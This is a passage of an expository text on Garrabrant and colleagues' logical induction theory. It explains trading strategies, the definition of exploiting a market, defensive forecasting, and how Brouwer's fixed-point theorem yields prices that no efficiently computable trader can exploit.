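for buying one share of φ on day *n*, since the trader gains a share and pays its price. A *trading strategy* for day *n* is a sum of such purchases, each multiplied by a quantity:

T = q₁ × (φ₁ − Pₙ(φ₁)) + … + qₖ × (φₖ − Pₙ(φₖ)).

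The quantities q₁, …, qₖ are expressible features of rank *n* or less. A trader only has to list the sentences and the quantities to specify a strategy, because the prices then determine the payment.

For instance, suppose that on day 7 φ costs 40 cents and ψ costs 30 cents, and the strategy is to buy three shares of φ and sell two of ψ. The purchase costs $1.20 and the sale brings in 60 cents, so the whole trade is

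−0.6 + 3φ − 2ψ.

Like the order on Goldbach's conjecture, this trade is worth zero at the day's own prices. The same is true of every strategy, because valuing each share at its price turns φᵢ − Pₙ(φᵢ) into Pₙ(φᵢ) − Pₙ(φᵢ), which is zero whatever quantity multiplies it. Under other valuations, the holdings can be worth something other than zero. If φ rises to 50 cents on day 8 and ψ stays where it was, they are worth 30 cents at the new prices. In a world where φ is true and ψ is false, they are worth $2.40.

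A strategy can contain any of the tests described above. Against the election prices of 30, 30 and 70 cents, a trader can let the quantity be

clip((P(Adams or Baker) − P(Adams) − P(Baker))/0.05),

then sell that many shares of "Adams or Baker will win" and buy that many of each of the others. The excess is 10 cents, twice the width of the slope, so the strategy trades one whole share of each and makes the familiar 10 cents. If the reasoner corrects its prices, the quantity falls to zero and the strategy does nothing.

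A *trader* is a sequence of trading strategies, one for each day. This definition allows a trader to buy shares on any day without having the money for them, whereas Ville's Skeptic had to keep his capital at or above zero. A trader's debts matter only in determining whether it has exploited the market.

### A sentence and its double negation

"It is not the case that it will not rain" is a roundabout way of saying "it will rain". In logical notation, the double negation of φ is ¬¬φ. It is true in exactly the same plausible worlds as φ, because those worlds follow the usual rule for "not", so the two sentences should have the same price. Garrabrant and colleagues use this pair to illustrate a strategy that needs no thresholds. On day 5, the trader buys

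P₅(¬¬φ) − P₅(φ)

shares of φ, and sells the same number of shares of ¬¬φ.

If φ costs 40 cents and ¬¬φ costs 55 cents, the quantity is 0.15.

| | Shares | Cash |
|---|---|---|
| buy φ at 40 cents | 0.15 | −6 cents |
| sell ¬¬φ at 55 cents | −0.15 | +8.25 cents |
| total | | +2.25 cents |

If φ is true, the trader's shares of φ pay 15 cents, and it owes 15 cents on the shares of ¬¬φ that it sold. If φ is false, neither kind of share pays anything. The trader keeps the 2.25 cents in both cases, and it doesn't have to wait for a proof.

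If the prices had been reversed, the same formula would have given a quantity of −0.15. The trader would have sold φ and bought ¬¬φ, again making 2.25 cents. The trader buys the cheaper sentence and sells the more expensive one because the quantity changes sign when the price difference does. When the prices are equal, it trades nothing.

Its profit is the square of the price difference, so a difference of 1 cent earns only a hundredth of a cent. To earn more, the trader can multiply the quantity by a constant. Multiplying by 100 gives an order for 15 shares and a sure gain of $2.25 at the original prices.

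### The program, the formula and the order

In this theory, a trader uses a program that receives only the number of the day and writes formulas that make up a trading strategy. The strategy then takes the prices up to and including that day and produces an order for particular numbers of shares.

The program for the double-negation trade writes the same formula every day, changing only the day's number. On day 5, the formula is to buy P₅(¬¬φ) − P₅(φ) shares of φ and sell the same number of shares of ¬¬φ. If the prices turn out to be 40 cents for φ and 55 cents for ¬¬φ, the trader buys 0.15 of a share of φ and sells 0.15 of a share of ¬¬φ.

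*Logical Inductor Notation and Definitions*, a guide to the paper's vocabulary, calls the program "blind" because only the strategy responds to the market. A trader is *efficiently computable* if some program can write each day's strategy in polynomial time. The guide notes that this limit applies only to the program. Working out the resulting order may take much longer, because the prices may take a long time to compute.

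The theory measures a program's speed against the day number *n*, whereas computer scientists usually measure it against the number of digits in the input, which is only seven on day 1,000,000. A program limited to *n*² steps can therefore take a trillion steps that day. Garrabrant and colleagues picture a trader who has longer to think each morning than the morning before and can write programs to help analyse the market.

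The program can use this time for calculations that don't fit into the formula. Suppose a trader should buy φ only if a million-step calculation gives the answer "yes". If the program restarts the calculation each day and spends *n*² steps on it on day *n*, it first finishes on day 1,000. Before then, it multiplies the quantity in the formula by 0. From day 1,000, it multiplies the quantity by 1 if the answer was "yes".

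The calculation can also concern the market's past. The market and the deductive process are both computable, so the trader's program can contain a copy of each and run them for as long as its time allows. Garrabrant and colleagues use a trader that searches in this way for old investments that are now certain to be profitable. Its program writes the result of each search into the formula as a 0 or a 1. The trader can thus make yes-or-no decisions about old prices once it has had time to compute them, because continuity restricts only how the formula's value depends on the prices that appear in it.

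A program may also contain a number that nobody knows how to find, such as the day after which some error in the prices becomes permanent, because the definition requires only that a suitable program exists.

*Market Logic I* describes a related market in which a trader is also essentially a sequence of strategies, each a roughly continuous function from prices to orders. The trader can change its strategy arbitrarily from day to day. The market-maker, who sets the prices, can predict the current day's combined orders perfectly but not those of later days.

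### A formula as a tree

The reasoner needs the formula rather than a finished order because it has to try out different prices in the formula. A programmer would usually store such a formula as a tree, with prices and fixed numbers as the leaves and each operation as a branching point that combines the results below it.

To store the rule for buying below 50 cents, the programmer first has to write it using only the basic ingredients. One way is

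max(0, −1 × max(−1, −5 + 10 × Pₙ(φ))),

which gives this tree:

```
max
├── 0
└── ×
    ├── −1
    └── max
        ├── −1
        └── +
            ├── −5
            └── ×
                ├── 10
                └── price of φ on day n
```

A computer works from the bottom up. At a price of 0.45, the lowest multiplication gives 4.5 and the addition gives −0.5. The inner maximum leaves −0.5 unchanged, multiplying by −1 gives 0.5, and the outer maximum leaves 0.5 unchanged, so the order is for half a share.

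The computer can also work up the tree without knowing the price, to find the range of possible orders. Since every price is between 0 and 1, the lowest multiplication gives something between 0 and 10, and the addition something between −5 and 5. The inner maximum raises the lower limit to −1. Multiplying by −1 gives a range from −5 to 1, and the outer maximum cuts this to 0 to 1. So the order can never exceed one share. Garrabrant and colleagues use a rougher version of this method, which tracks only absolute values, to limit the size of any order before the prices are known. For this tree, it gives a limit of 15 shares, which is far higher than necessary but still finite.

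PyPI's *Logical induction in Python* documents a working program of this kind, which its developer designed for simplicity over speed. The program treats trading formulas as a small language whose components follow the list in the paper's appendix. It stores each day's beliefs as a table of sentences and their prices, and the history as a list of these tables. It can therefore look up the value of a leaf such as "price of φ on day *n*" using only the day and the sentence. The part of the program that updates the prices takes a trader's formulas as one of its inputs.

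### Keeping track of past trades

A trader that buys φ every day the price is below 50 cents may accumulate shares forever. To stop at one share, the trader needs a formula that accounts for how many shares it already holds. The program can't always supply this number, because it depends on recent prices that the program may not have had time to compute, but the formula can recalculate it from the price history.

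Let gₙ be the threshold for buying below 50 cents on day *n*, Tₙ the number of shares the trader buys that day, and Hₙ the number it holds afterwards. Starting from H₀ = 0, the trader uses

Tₙ = (1 − Hₙ₋₁) × gₙ

Hₙ = Hₙ₋₁ + Tₙ.

It buys a fraction gₙ of the amount it still needs to reach one share.

| Day | Price of φ | gₙ | Shares bought | Shares held |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45 cents | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
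| 2 | 45 cents | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 38 cents | 1 | 0.25 | 1 |
| 4 | 30 cents | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Writing this out as a single expression would soon take too long. The expression for Hₙ contains Hₙ₋₁ twice, once directly and once inside Tₙ. Each of those contains Hₙ₋₂ twice, and so on, so the length roughly doubles every day. The expression for H₃₁ would contain more than a billion copies of H₁.

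The theory avoids this by letting a formula consist of several lines, each naming a quantity that later lines can use. The trader needs three lines a day, for gₙ, Tₙ and Hₙ, so only 93 by day 31. In the tree, a named quantity is a branch that several places share. Garrabrant and colleagues compare their expressible features to arithmetic circuits, networks of additions and multiplications in which one result can feed into many others. They apply the same method elsewhere to a trader that both buys and sells, and always holds between zero and one share. That trader needs 3*n* + 2 lines on day *n*.

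The program has to write out the whole history each day, since the formula must be complete in itself. This is one reason for allowing any polynomial time limit. Under a limit of *n*² steps, a trader that used all its time every day would need about *n*³/3 steps to write out its first *n* strategies together, so it could not refer back to them. If polynomials of any degree are allowed, the trader can take those *n*³/3 steps. Garrabrant and colleagues say that their framework would also work with a stricter limit such as *n*². The reasoner could then set its prices faster, but it would face weaker traders and learn less from them.

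When a formula uses named lines, working out the order can take much more computation than writing the formula. Suppose the first line is the price of φ, and each later line squares the previous one. A program can write 100 such lines in an instant, but the last line is the price raised to the power 2⁹⁹. If the price is 0.9, writing that number exactly takes more than 10²⁹ decimal digits. The theory still counts this program as an efficiently computable trader. The reasoner has to do the arithmetic, and it can take any finite amount of time.

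## What it means to exploit a market

A trader can buy shares without having the money for them, so a large profit proves little by itself. The definition of exploitation in Garrabrant and colleagues therefore limits a trader's losses as well as setting how much it must gain.

### The definition

All of a trader's orders up to and including day *n* add up to a portfolio of cash and shares. Like the portfolio in the Goldbach example, it has a value in each world. The trader's *plausible net worths* on day *n* are the portfolio's values in all the worlds that are plausible on that day.

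Now put the plausible net worths from every day into a single set. It contains the number

W(T₁ + T₂ + … + Tₙ)

for every day *n* and every world W that is plausible on day *n*, where Tᵢ is the trade that the trader's strategy produces on day *i* at the market's prices. The trader *exploits* the market if this set is bounded below but not bounded above.

"Bounded below" means that the trader's losses never exceed some fixed amount. It may be a dollar or a billion dollars, and nobody has to announce it beforehand, but the same amount must cover every day and every world plausible on that day. "Not bounded above" means that for any profit you name, the trader has made more on some day, in at least one world plausible on that day. A bigger profit may need a later day and a different world.

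A world counts only on the days when it is plausible. Once a proof rules it out, later days' accounts exclude it, but the losses calculated for that world on earlier days stay in the set.

### Buying "1+1=2" at 50 cents

Garrabrant and colleagues introduce the definition with an example of a market that always prices "1+1=2" at 50 cents. Suppose the deductive process lists this theorem on day 10, and a trader buys one share every day. After *n* days, the trader has paid *n*/2 dollars for *n* shares.

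| Day | Net worth where 1+1=2 | Net worth where 1+1≠2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +$0.50 | −$0.50 |
| 5 | +$2.50 | −$2.50 |
| 9 | +$4.50 | −$4.50 |
| 10 | +$5.00 | no longer plausible |
| 100 | +$50.00 | no longer plausible |

The lowest number in the set is −$4.50, on day 9. From day 10 on, each new share costs 50 cents and is worth $1 in every plausible world, so the trader gains 50 cents a day without end and therefore exploits the market.

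If the proof had taken until day 1,000,001, the trader would have been as much as $500,000 down the day before, but it would still have exploited the market. The size of the loss doesn't matter in the definition because a trader can always place smaller orders. If the trader in the table bought two-ninths of a share a day, it would never be more than $1 down, and from day 10 it would gain about 11 cents a day.

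Any trader that exploits a market can do so without ever losing more than $1. If it never loses more than *b* dollars, it can divide all its orders by *b*. Its gains shrink by the same factor but still have no limit. Allowing any fixed loss therefore makes the same markets exploitable as allowing a loss of $1, the amount that Skeptic may risk in his game against Forecaster.

### Profit on shares that never pay

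Garrabrant and colleagues also show that a trader can exploit a market without owning a share of any sentence that is ever proved.

Suppose the axioms prove "φ or ψ" but neither sentence alone. A trader buys 10 shares of φ at 20 cents and 10 shares of ψ at 30 cents, for $5 in all. Once the deductive process lists "φ or ψ", at least one of the sentences is true in every plausible world. The shares are then worth at least $10, so the trader is at least $5 ahead, and $15 ahead in a world where both sentences are true. If the trader can make the same purchases every day, it exploits the market.

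Neither φ nor ψ will ever be proved, but the trader still profits because the whole portfolio is worth at least a fixed amount in every plausible world, even though each sentence in it is true in some of those worlds and false in others. The simplest such pair is a sentence that the axioms neither prove nor disprove, and its negation.

### Buying ever cheaper shares

In both of these examples, the trader eventually comes out ahead in every plausible world, but the definition doesn't require this. Suppose the axioms neither prove nor refute φ, and its price falls towards zero. A trader buys one share when the price is at or below 50 cents, another when it is at or below 25 cents, another at 12.5 cents, and so on. The trader never spends more than $1 in total, so it is never more than $1 down.

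After ten purchases the trader owns ten shares. In a world where φ is true, these are worth $10, which puts the trader at least $9 ahead. Such a world is plausible every day because the axioms never refute φ. The number of shares also grows without limit, so the trader exploits the market, even though no proof will ever show that φ is true and the trader has lost its money in many plausible worlds. Garrabrant and colleagues use a version of this trader with smooth thresholds to prove that if no efficiently computable trader exploits a market, the price of a sentence can approach zero only if the axioms refute it.

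### Traders that don't exploit

Suppose the trader that bought φ and ψ for $5 does so only once. It is sure to make between $5 and $15, so its net worth is bounded above and it doesn't exploit the market. Buying a million times as many shares would raise the limit to $15 million, but there would still be a limit. These prices fail the ordinary Dutch book test immediately, but exploitation requires profits that grow without limit. The definition has to be this lenient because on every day there is a Dutch book against any prices that a program can compute.

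Another trader buys one share a day, always at 50 cents, in a sentence that the axioms neither prove nor disprove. For the first nine days its accounts are the same as those of the trader that bought "1+1=2", but no proof arrives on day 10 or any other day. After 100 days it is $50 ahead in some plausible worlds and $50 behind in others, and both amounts keep growing. Its gains have no limit, but neither do its losses, so it doesn't exploit the market.

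Doubling the stake after every loss, as Skeptic could if nothing limited his debts, fails for the same reason. Suppose the market prices a new sentence at 50 cents each day, the deductive process settles it the next day, and true and false sentences alternate as irregularly as heads and tails. If the trader bets $1 at the start and after each win, every win leaves it $1 better off than the previous win did, so its profits have no upper limit. But longer runs of losses will always come, and some will cost far more than the trader has won so far.

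If no run of losses were ever longer than ten, a trader that doubled its bet after each loss would exploit the market. After ten losses in a row it would be at most $1,023 down and would bet $1,024 next, so its net worth would never fall below −$2,047. The prices would be at fault, because a sentence that came after ten false ones would be certain to be true but would cost only 50 cents.

A trader can be right about every sentence it buys and still not exploit the market. Suppose that on day *n* it buys a share of a theorem φₙ for 50 cents, and that the deductive process lists φₙ on day *n*². By day 100 the trader has spent $50 on 100 shares, but only the first ten theorems have been listed. If some plausible world makes the other 90 sentences false, the trader is $40 down in that world. By day 10,000 it could be $4,900 down. Every share will eventually make a profit, but the amount the trader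 could lose in the meantime keeps growing.

The trader can fix this by holding only one share at a time. It buys φ₂ on day 2 and waits for the proof on day 4, then buys φ₄ and waits until day 16, then buys φ₁₆ and waits until day 256. It is never more than 50 cents down and gains 50 cents with each proof, so it exploits the market. The definition sets no deadline, although the profits come very slowly. By day 65,536 the trader has made $2, and the next 50 cents arrives after more than four billion days. Garrabrant and colleagues limit their traders in a similar way, by counting the shares whose sentences have not yet been proved.

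### The logical induction criterion

A market satisfies the *logical induction criterion* if no efficiently computable trader exploits it. Garrabrant and colleagues call such a market a *logical inductor* and prove that one exists for every deductive process.

An efficiently computable trader with limited losses can make only limited profits from a logical inductor. No single limit on profits applies to all such traders, because one trader can always place the same orders as another in larger amounts.

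Whether a trader exploits a market depends on the deductive process. Suppose one process lists φ on day 100, another lists "not φ" on day 100, and a market prices φ at 99 cents every day. A trader that sells a share of φ every day exploits the market under the second process, but under the first it loses a cent a day without limit. A trader that buys a share every day exploits the market under the first process, because its profit of a cent a day eventually exceeds any fixed amount. To resist both buyers and sellers, the market's price for φ has to approach $1 after the process lists φ, or $0 after it lists "not φ".

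The table compares exploitation with the two earlier tests.

| | Dutch book | Skeptic's game | Exploitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opponent | any finite set of trades, however hard to find | any betting strategy | any efficiently computable trader |
| Loss allowed | none | the first dollar | any fixed amount |
| Gain required | any sure profit, however small | a large multiple of the first dollar | more than any amount you name |
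| What settles the value | every possible world | the outcomes, as Reality reveals them | the worlds plausible on each day |

The logical induction criterion is weaker than the Dutch book test in that it excludes traders that take too long to compute and doesn't count profits that stop growing. It is stricter in another respect, because a trader can exploit the market without being guaranteed a profit. The trader that buys ever cheaper shares of φ does this, even though the reasoner keeps the trader's money in the worlds where φ is false. Prices can therefore pass the Dutch book test every day and still fail the logical induction criterion.

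### Which traders to allow

The criterion has to limit the traders' computing time, because any market can be exploited by some trader that a program can produce. Let χₙ be a sentence that means "the market prices χₙ below 50 cents on day *n*". If the price is below 50 cents, χₙ is true and a buyer gains more than 50 cents a share. If the price is 50 cents or more, χₙ is false and a seller gains at least 50 cents a share. The market is computable, so a trader with enough time can run the market's own program to find the price, then buy or sell accordingly. It exploits the market by trading one share at a time and waiting for each proof before the next trade.

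The exact limit is a matter of choice, however. Garrabrant and colleagues say their framework needs only ways to list the permitted traders and the provable sentences.

Another proposed version of the criterion changes what the traders can see. For example, a trader might see randomly drawn answers instead of prices. If φ cost 70 cents, the trader would receive "true" with probability 0.7 and "false" otherwise. Since chance would then affect the trades, the criterion would require that the traders have probability zero of exploiting the market.

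A logical inductor also contains markets that traders with much more computing time can't exploit. *Logical Inductors contain Logical Inductors over other complexity classes* proves this by keeping only the price lists for days 4, 16, 256, 65,536 and so on, where the *n*th number is 2 to the power 2ⁿ. The proof renumbers these as days 1, 2, 3, 4 and so on, and selects and renumbers the sets of theorems in the same way. Even exponential-time traders can't exploit the resulting market.

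For the proof, suppose an exponential-time trader exploits this shorter market. Writing its order for day *n* takes at most about 2 to the power *n*ᶜ steps, for some fixed number *c*. Another trader could then copy its orders in the original market, trading only on days 4, 16, 256 and so on. If *c* is 2, the order for day 10 takes about 2¹⁰⁰ steps, but the copying trader doesn't need it until day 2¹⁰²⁴, and 2¹⁰⁰ is tiny compared with 2¹⁰²⁴. In general 2ⁿ outgrows *n*ᶜ, so the copying trader runs in polynomial time.

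On the days in between, the copying trader's portfolio doesn't change, and every world that is still plausible was already plausible on its last trading day, so those days add no new values to its set of net worths. The copying trader exploits the original market just as the first trader exploits the shorter one, which is impossible if the original market is a logical inductor.

A reasoner can protect itself from stronger traders by using far fewer of its price lists. But good prices on a few days don't protect a market on the rest. If a market had excellent prices on days 4, 16 and 256 and absurd ones on all the other days, a polynomial-time trader could exploit it on those other days.

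One can also design a market from the start so that a larger class of traders cannot exploit it. The result is still a logical inductor, because the larger class includes all the polynomial-time traders. The forum post *the set of logical inductors is not convex* uses such a market to answer a question from Sam Eisenstat, showing that the average of two logical inductors over the same deductive process is not always a logical inductor.

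The counterexample uses the sentences χₙ again, this time about prices in the first market. That market's price for χₙ approaches 50 cents, because a price well below 50 cents would be too cheap, since it makes the sentence true, and a price well above would be too expensive, since it makes the sentence false. Traders with time to compute the first market's prices cannot exploit the second market, so the second market's price for χₙ is close to $1 when the sentence is true and close to zero when it is false.

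The average of the two prices is then about 75 cents for a true sentence and 25 cents for a false one. A trader that has no time to compute the first market's prices can still tell from the average whether the sentence is true. It buys at 75 cents if the sentence is true or sells at 25 cents if it is false, and gains about 25 cents a share either way. The trader couldn't make this profit in either market alone, because each market's prices either don't show it the answer or already fully reflect it.

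### Prices that never change

The definition of exploitation also applies to price lists that no program can compute. *No Constant Distribution Can be a Logical Inductor*, another forum post, considers a reasoner that posts the same coherent prices every day. There is no Dutch book against these prices, but the post describes a trader that exploits them.

Suppose the axioms are consistent with every combination of answers to an endless series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether each toss of a coin they don't mention lands heads. The first ten questions have 1,024 possible combinations of answers, exactly one of which is correct. The coherent prices of these combinations add up to $1, so at least one costs no more than 1/1,024 of a dollar, about a tenth of a cent.

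The trader works through every combination of one answer, then every combination of two, and so on. Each day it sells the shares it bought the day before and spends $1 on the next combination. The prices never change, so it always gets its dollar back and is never more than $1 down. On the day it buys the cheapest combination of ten answers, it holds at least 1,024 shares. In a world where that combination is correct, it is at least $1,023 ahead. With twenty answers it is over $1 million ahead, and the gain keeps growing with longer combinations, so it has no upper limit.

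The prices of a logical inductor approach a fixed, coherent price list over time. Oddly, a reasoner that could skip to that final list and post it every day would fail the criterion that the original market met. The post takes this as a sign that the criterion is too strong.

The trader's profits are peculiar. In any one world, it is $1 down on most days. Its net worth jumps when it happens to hold a combination that is correct in that world, but the next day it sells those shares for the $1 it paid. The post suggests two ways to stop such a trader from counting as an exploiter. One is to require that the worlds in which its gains are unlimited together have positive probability. The other is to require that its net worth in some world keeps rising towards infinity, rather than only reaching ever higher peaks.

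A commenter below the post argues that the second change wouldn't help. A trader could look for a sequence of sentences φ₁, φ₂, φ₃, … such that the first *n* joined by "and" cost at most 1/2ⁿ of a dollar. It would spend 50 cents on φ₁, 25 cents on "φ₁ and φ₂", 12.5 cents on the first three joined together, and so on. Each purchase buys at least one share, and together they cost no more than $1. In a world where all the sentences are true, the trader's net worth rises forever and never falls. The commenter leaves out the details needed to make the trader's orders continuous but expects them to be routine.

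In later online discussions, researchers have described a different *weak* criterion, under which a trader exploits the market only if it actually makes the money. A trader that merely holds more and more shares that pay in less and less probable worlds doesn't count. Some fixed price lists meet this criterion, but only if someone has fitted them to one deductive process by including at the start all the theorems that the process will ever list. A reasoner that has to learn from proofs as they arrive can't rely on such foreknowledge.

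The same discussions therefore propose a *universal* criterion. A rule that sets each day's prices from the theorems listed so far meets this criterion if it produces a logical inductor for every deductive process. One participant recalls an unpublished theorem that any rule meeting the universal form of the weak criterion also meets the universal form of the original one. According to another account, the two criteria agree whenever the market is computable. Both claims are informal and lack proofs, and both come with a warning that the exact statement may differ.

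Even without that theorem, the objection about fixed prices doesn't apply to any market a program could produce. No program can compute a coherent price list for arithmetic, so a computable list that never changes must allow a Dutch book. Once the deductive process has listed the theorems that make the profit certain, a trader can repeat the same trades every day and so exploit the market under both the weak criterion and the original one.

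## Finding prices that no trader in a class can exploit

A market that meets the logical induction criterion must respond to new theorems without letting any efficiently computable trader profit from it forever. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that such a market exists by describing a program that produces one. Each day the program receives the traders' formulas before it sets prices, so it can search for prices at which the formulas give no profitable order. The simplest case has one sentence and one trader.

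### One sentence, one trader

Suppose the trader orders S(*p*) = 0.6 − *p* shares when the price is *p* dollars. It buys a tenth of a share at 50 cents and sells a tenth at 70 cents. It orders nothing at 60 cents, so the reasoner can set that price and be sure of losing nothing.

If a trader buys one share at every price, no price will stop it from buying, so the reasoner charges $1 a share. The trader then breaks even if the sentence is true and loses $1 if it is false. If a trader always sells, the reasoner sets the price at zero.

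In *Defensive Forecasting*, Vovk, Takemura and Shafer prove that one of these solutions always works if the order is a continuous function of the price. A continuous function that is positive at one price and negative at another is zero somewhere in between. So if the order is never zero, the trader either buys at every price or sells at every price. In Skeptic's game, Forecaster can therefore stop Skeptic's capital from ever growing, even if Reality sides with Skeptic. The only change to the game is that Skeptic has to announce his formula for each day's order before he sees that day's price.

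Forecaster can find the price by repeated halving. She tries 50 cents first. If Skeptic would buy at that price, she looks between 50 cents and $1, and otherwise between zero and 50 cents. She then tries the middle of the remaining range and repeats the process. If Skeptic's order is 0.6 − *p*, she tries 50, 75, 62.5 and 56.25 cents, closing in on 60. After ten steps the range is less than a tenth of a cent wide.

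Vovk's *Predictions as statements and decisions* traces the idea to Leonid Levin. In 1976 Levin showed that any statistical test that meets a mild continuity condition has a probability forecast that passes it whatever happens. No program can compute Levin's ideal forecasts. Akimichi Takemura found the version for the betting game in 2004. It deals with one day at a time, and a program can compute its forecasts if one can compute Skeptic's formulas.

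### Forecasts that satisfy a single trader

Prices that one trader cannot exploit may still be poor forecasts. Suppose Skeptic buys if events have so far happened more often than the prices implied, and sells if they have happened less often. His order does not depend on that day's price, so Forecaster charges $1 on the days he buys and nothing on the days he sells. Vovk and colleagues show that the total of the prices then never differs from the total of the outcomes by more than 1. After 100 days, the average price is within one percentage point of the frequency of the events, even though every forecast is either 0% or 100%.

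A more demanding Skeptic compares today's price with the outcomes on earlier days when the price was similar. In the version that they tested, the order at price *p* is the sum, over all earlier days, of

exp(−(*p* − *pᵢ*)²/4σ²) × (*yᵢ* − *pᵢ*),

where *pᵢ* and *yᵢ* are the price and outcome on day *i*. The first factor is close to 1 if the old price was near *p* and close to zero if it wasn't, and σ sets how near it has to be. If events priced around 30 cents have mostly happened, Skeptic buys at 30 cents, so Forecaster moves her price elsewhere.

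In a simulation of 1,000 coin tosses with σ at 0.01, this method's prices were almost indistinguishable from those of Laplace's rule, which takes the observed frequency after adding one imaginary success and one imaginary failure. The simulation then continued with 1,000 failures in a row, followed by 1,000 successes. The method's prices fell fairly quickly during the failures. Laplace's rule would still have given about 25% after them, since it weighs all the tosses equally. When the successes began, the method's prices rose again, but slowed around 50 cents.

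### The sentence "my price is below 50 cents"

If a trader's order can jump as the price changes, there may be no safe price. Suppose a trader buys one share at any price below 50 cents and sells one at 50 cents or more. At 49 cents it gains 51 cents if the sentence is true, and at 50 cents it gains 50 cents if the sentence is false. Whatever price the reasoner chooses, the trader gains at least 50 cents in one of the two outcomes.

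A trader with enough time can exploit any computable market by trading on the sentence "my price today is below 50 cents". The sentence is true exactly when its price is below 50 cents, so the trader profits every time by buying below that price and selling otherwise. The statistician Philip Dawid used a similar sequence of events to show that no forecasting method can match the observed frequencies on every sequence. Each event in his sequence happens exactly when its forecast is below 0.5, so events with forecasts below 0.5 always happen and the rest never do.

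Garrabrant and colleagues imagine a friend with a brain scanner that reads your degrees of belief very precisely. She asks how confident you are of this claim: "at ten tomorrow morning, you will believe this claim to a degree below 80%". If you become very confident that the claim is true, your belief is above 80%, which makes the claim false. If you become confident that it is false, your belief is below 80%, which makes it true. Your belief ends up so close to 80% that you can't tell which side of the line the scanner will show.

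A market with continuous traders treats such sentences the same way. If a slope replaces the jump at 50 cents, the trader buys one share at 49 cents, sells one at 51, and orders (0.5 − *p*)/0.01 shares at a price *p* in between. At 50 cents it orders nothing, even though the sentence is then false and selling a share would gain 50 cents. But a continuous trader that sold a whole share at 50 cents would also sell nearly a whole share at a price just below, where the sentence is true and sellers lose.

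Vovk and colleagues conclude that on Dawid's sequence, forecasts designed to satisfy a wide enough range of continuous tests approach 0.5. The forecasts slightly below 0.5 are still always too low and the others always too high, but someone who measures the forecasts to a limited precision can't detect this because the two kinds look the same.

The reasoner can also deal with a trader that jumps by drawing the price at random. Vovk (2007), in *Continuous and randomized defensive forecasting*, shows that a tiny amount of randomness is enough. For the trader that switches at 50 cents, the reasoner can toss a coin to choose between 49.9 and 50.1 cents.

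| Price drawn | Trader's order | Gain if true | Gain if false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 49.9 cents | buy 1 share | +50.1 cents | −49.9 cents |
| 50.1 cents | sell 1 share | −49.9 cents | +50.1 cents |
| average | | +0.1 cents | +0.1 cents |

The trader gains a tenth of a cent on average, and bringing the two prices closer together makes this gain as small as you like. But this works only if the outcome is settled before the coin lands. If the sentence is about the price drawn, and is true at 49.9 cents and false at 50.1, the trader gains 50.1 cents either way. Garrabrant and his co-authors want to price sentences like this too, so they restrict the traders to continuous formulas instead.

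### Prices for many sentences

With several sentences, the reasoner can't set the prices one at a time, because the order for one sentence may depend on the price of another. The solution is to adjust all the prices together. Suppose the trader's formula mentions *k* sentences, with prices p₁, …, pₖ, and orders aᵢ shares of sentence *i* at those prices. The adjustment changes each price to

max(0, min(1, pᵢ + aᵢ)).

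The price adjustment raises a sentence's price by the number of shares the trader would buy, or lowers it by the number the trader would sell, while keeping every price between 0 and 1. Garrabrant and colleagues remark that adding a number of shares to a price is odd, but it works.

If this adjustment leaves a list of prices unchanged, the trader can't profit at those prices. When the trader buys shares of a sentence, the adjustment raises the price unless it is already at the $1 maximum, so the price must be $1, and a share that costs $1 never makes a profit. Likewise, when the trader sells shares of a sentence, the price must be $0, and selling a share for nothing never makes a profit. The gain aᵢ(W(φᵢ) − pᵢ) is therefore zero or less for every sentence φᵢ in every world W, and so is the total gain.

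Brouwer's fixed-point theorem shows that such a list exists. It states that if a continuous rule sends each point of a solid cube to a point of the same cube, at least one point is sent to itself. For example, if a street map lies flat on the ground in the city it shows, one point on the map lies exactly over the place it represents. The possible price lists form a square for two sentences, a cube for three, and a cube with *k* dimensions for *k* sentences. The adjustment sends each point of this cube to a point of the same cube, and it is continuous because the trader's formulas are.

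The theorem guarantees that at least one suitable list of prices exists, but it doesn't provide a method for finding one, and there may be many. Take the double-negation trader. At prices of 40 cents for φ and 55 cents for ¬¬φ, it buys 0.15 of a share of φ and sells the same amount of ¬¬φ, so the adjustment swaps the two prices. The next adjustment swaps them back, and repeating the process never settles on a list. Any two equal prices stay the same, whether they are both 20 cents or both 90 cents.

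*Defensive forecasting for linear protocols* proves a related theorem in which Forecaster chooses only from weighted averages of the possible outcomes. If each outcome lists which sentences are true and which are false in a consistent world, her prices are coherent as well as safe. Garrabrant and his co-authors' reasoner doesn't know which worlds are consistent, so it chooses from the whole cube. The reasoner's prices for a sentence and its negation need not add up to $1 unless a trader can profit from the difference.

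### Searching for prices that a program can write

The list of prices that Brouwer's theorem guarantees may include some that aren't fractions of whole numbers. For example, if a trader orders ½ − *p*² shares, the order is zero only when the price *p* is the square root of ½, or 0.70710678…, whose digits never end or repeat. The market must therefore use a nearby fraction, which lets the trader gain a little.

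On day *n*, Garrabrant and colleagues allow a gain of up to 2⁻ⁿ dollars in any world. On day 10 this is just under a tenth of a cent.

| Price tried | Order | Largest possible gain | Allowed on day 10? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | buy 0.01 shares | 0.3 cents | no |
| 0.71 | sell 0.0041 shares | 0.29 cents | no |
| 0.707 | buy 0.000151 shares | 0.0044 cents | yes |

MarketMaker is the part of the program that finds the prices. It goes through the lists of fractional prices one by one and stops at the first where the trader's largest gain is at most 2⁻ⁿ. Each check takes a finite time, because if the trader's formula mentions *k* sentences, there are at most 2ᵏ different worlds to check. The search always ends, because the trader's largest gain depends continuously on the prices. By Brouwer's theorem, there is a list at which this gain is zero or less, so the gain is below 2⁻ⁿ at every list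 close enough to that one, and some of those lists contain only fractions.

Over all days, the trader gains less than ½ + ¼ + ⅛ + …, which is $1. So for any one trader, however long its program takes to run, MarketMaker produces a market that the trader doesn't exploit. MarketMaker doesn't need the deductive process, because this limit on gains holds in every world, including the contradictory ones.

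### Limiting what each trader can lose

A market needs to resist every efficiently computable trader at once. It isn't enough to add up all the traders' orders and give the total to MarketMaker as if it came from a single trader. If one trader makes 50 cents a day forever while another loses 50 cents a day, their total gain is zero, so MarketMaker would still output prices that the first trader exploits.

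The remedy is to give each trader a budget, so that the second trader soon runs out of money and can no longer hide the gains of the first. Let *b* be the budget in dollars and Tᵢ the trade on day *i*. On day *n*, the trader's remaining money in a world W is

M(W) = *b* + W(T₁ + … + Tₙ₋₁),

and the loss it would make there on today's trade is L(W) = −W(Tₙ). A part of the program called Budgeter multiplies the whole order by the smallest value, among the worlds plausible on day *n*, of

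1/max(1, L(W)/M(W)).

Suppose there are three plausible worlds to consider.

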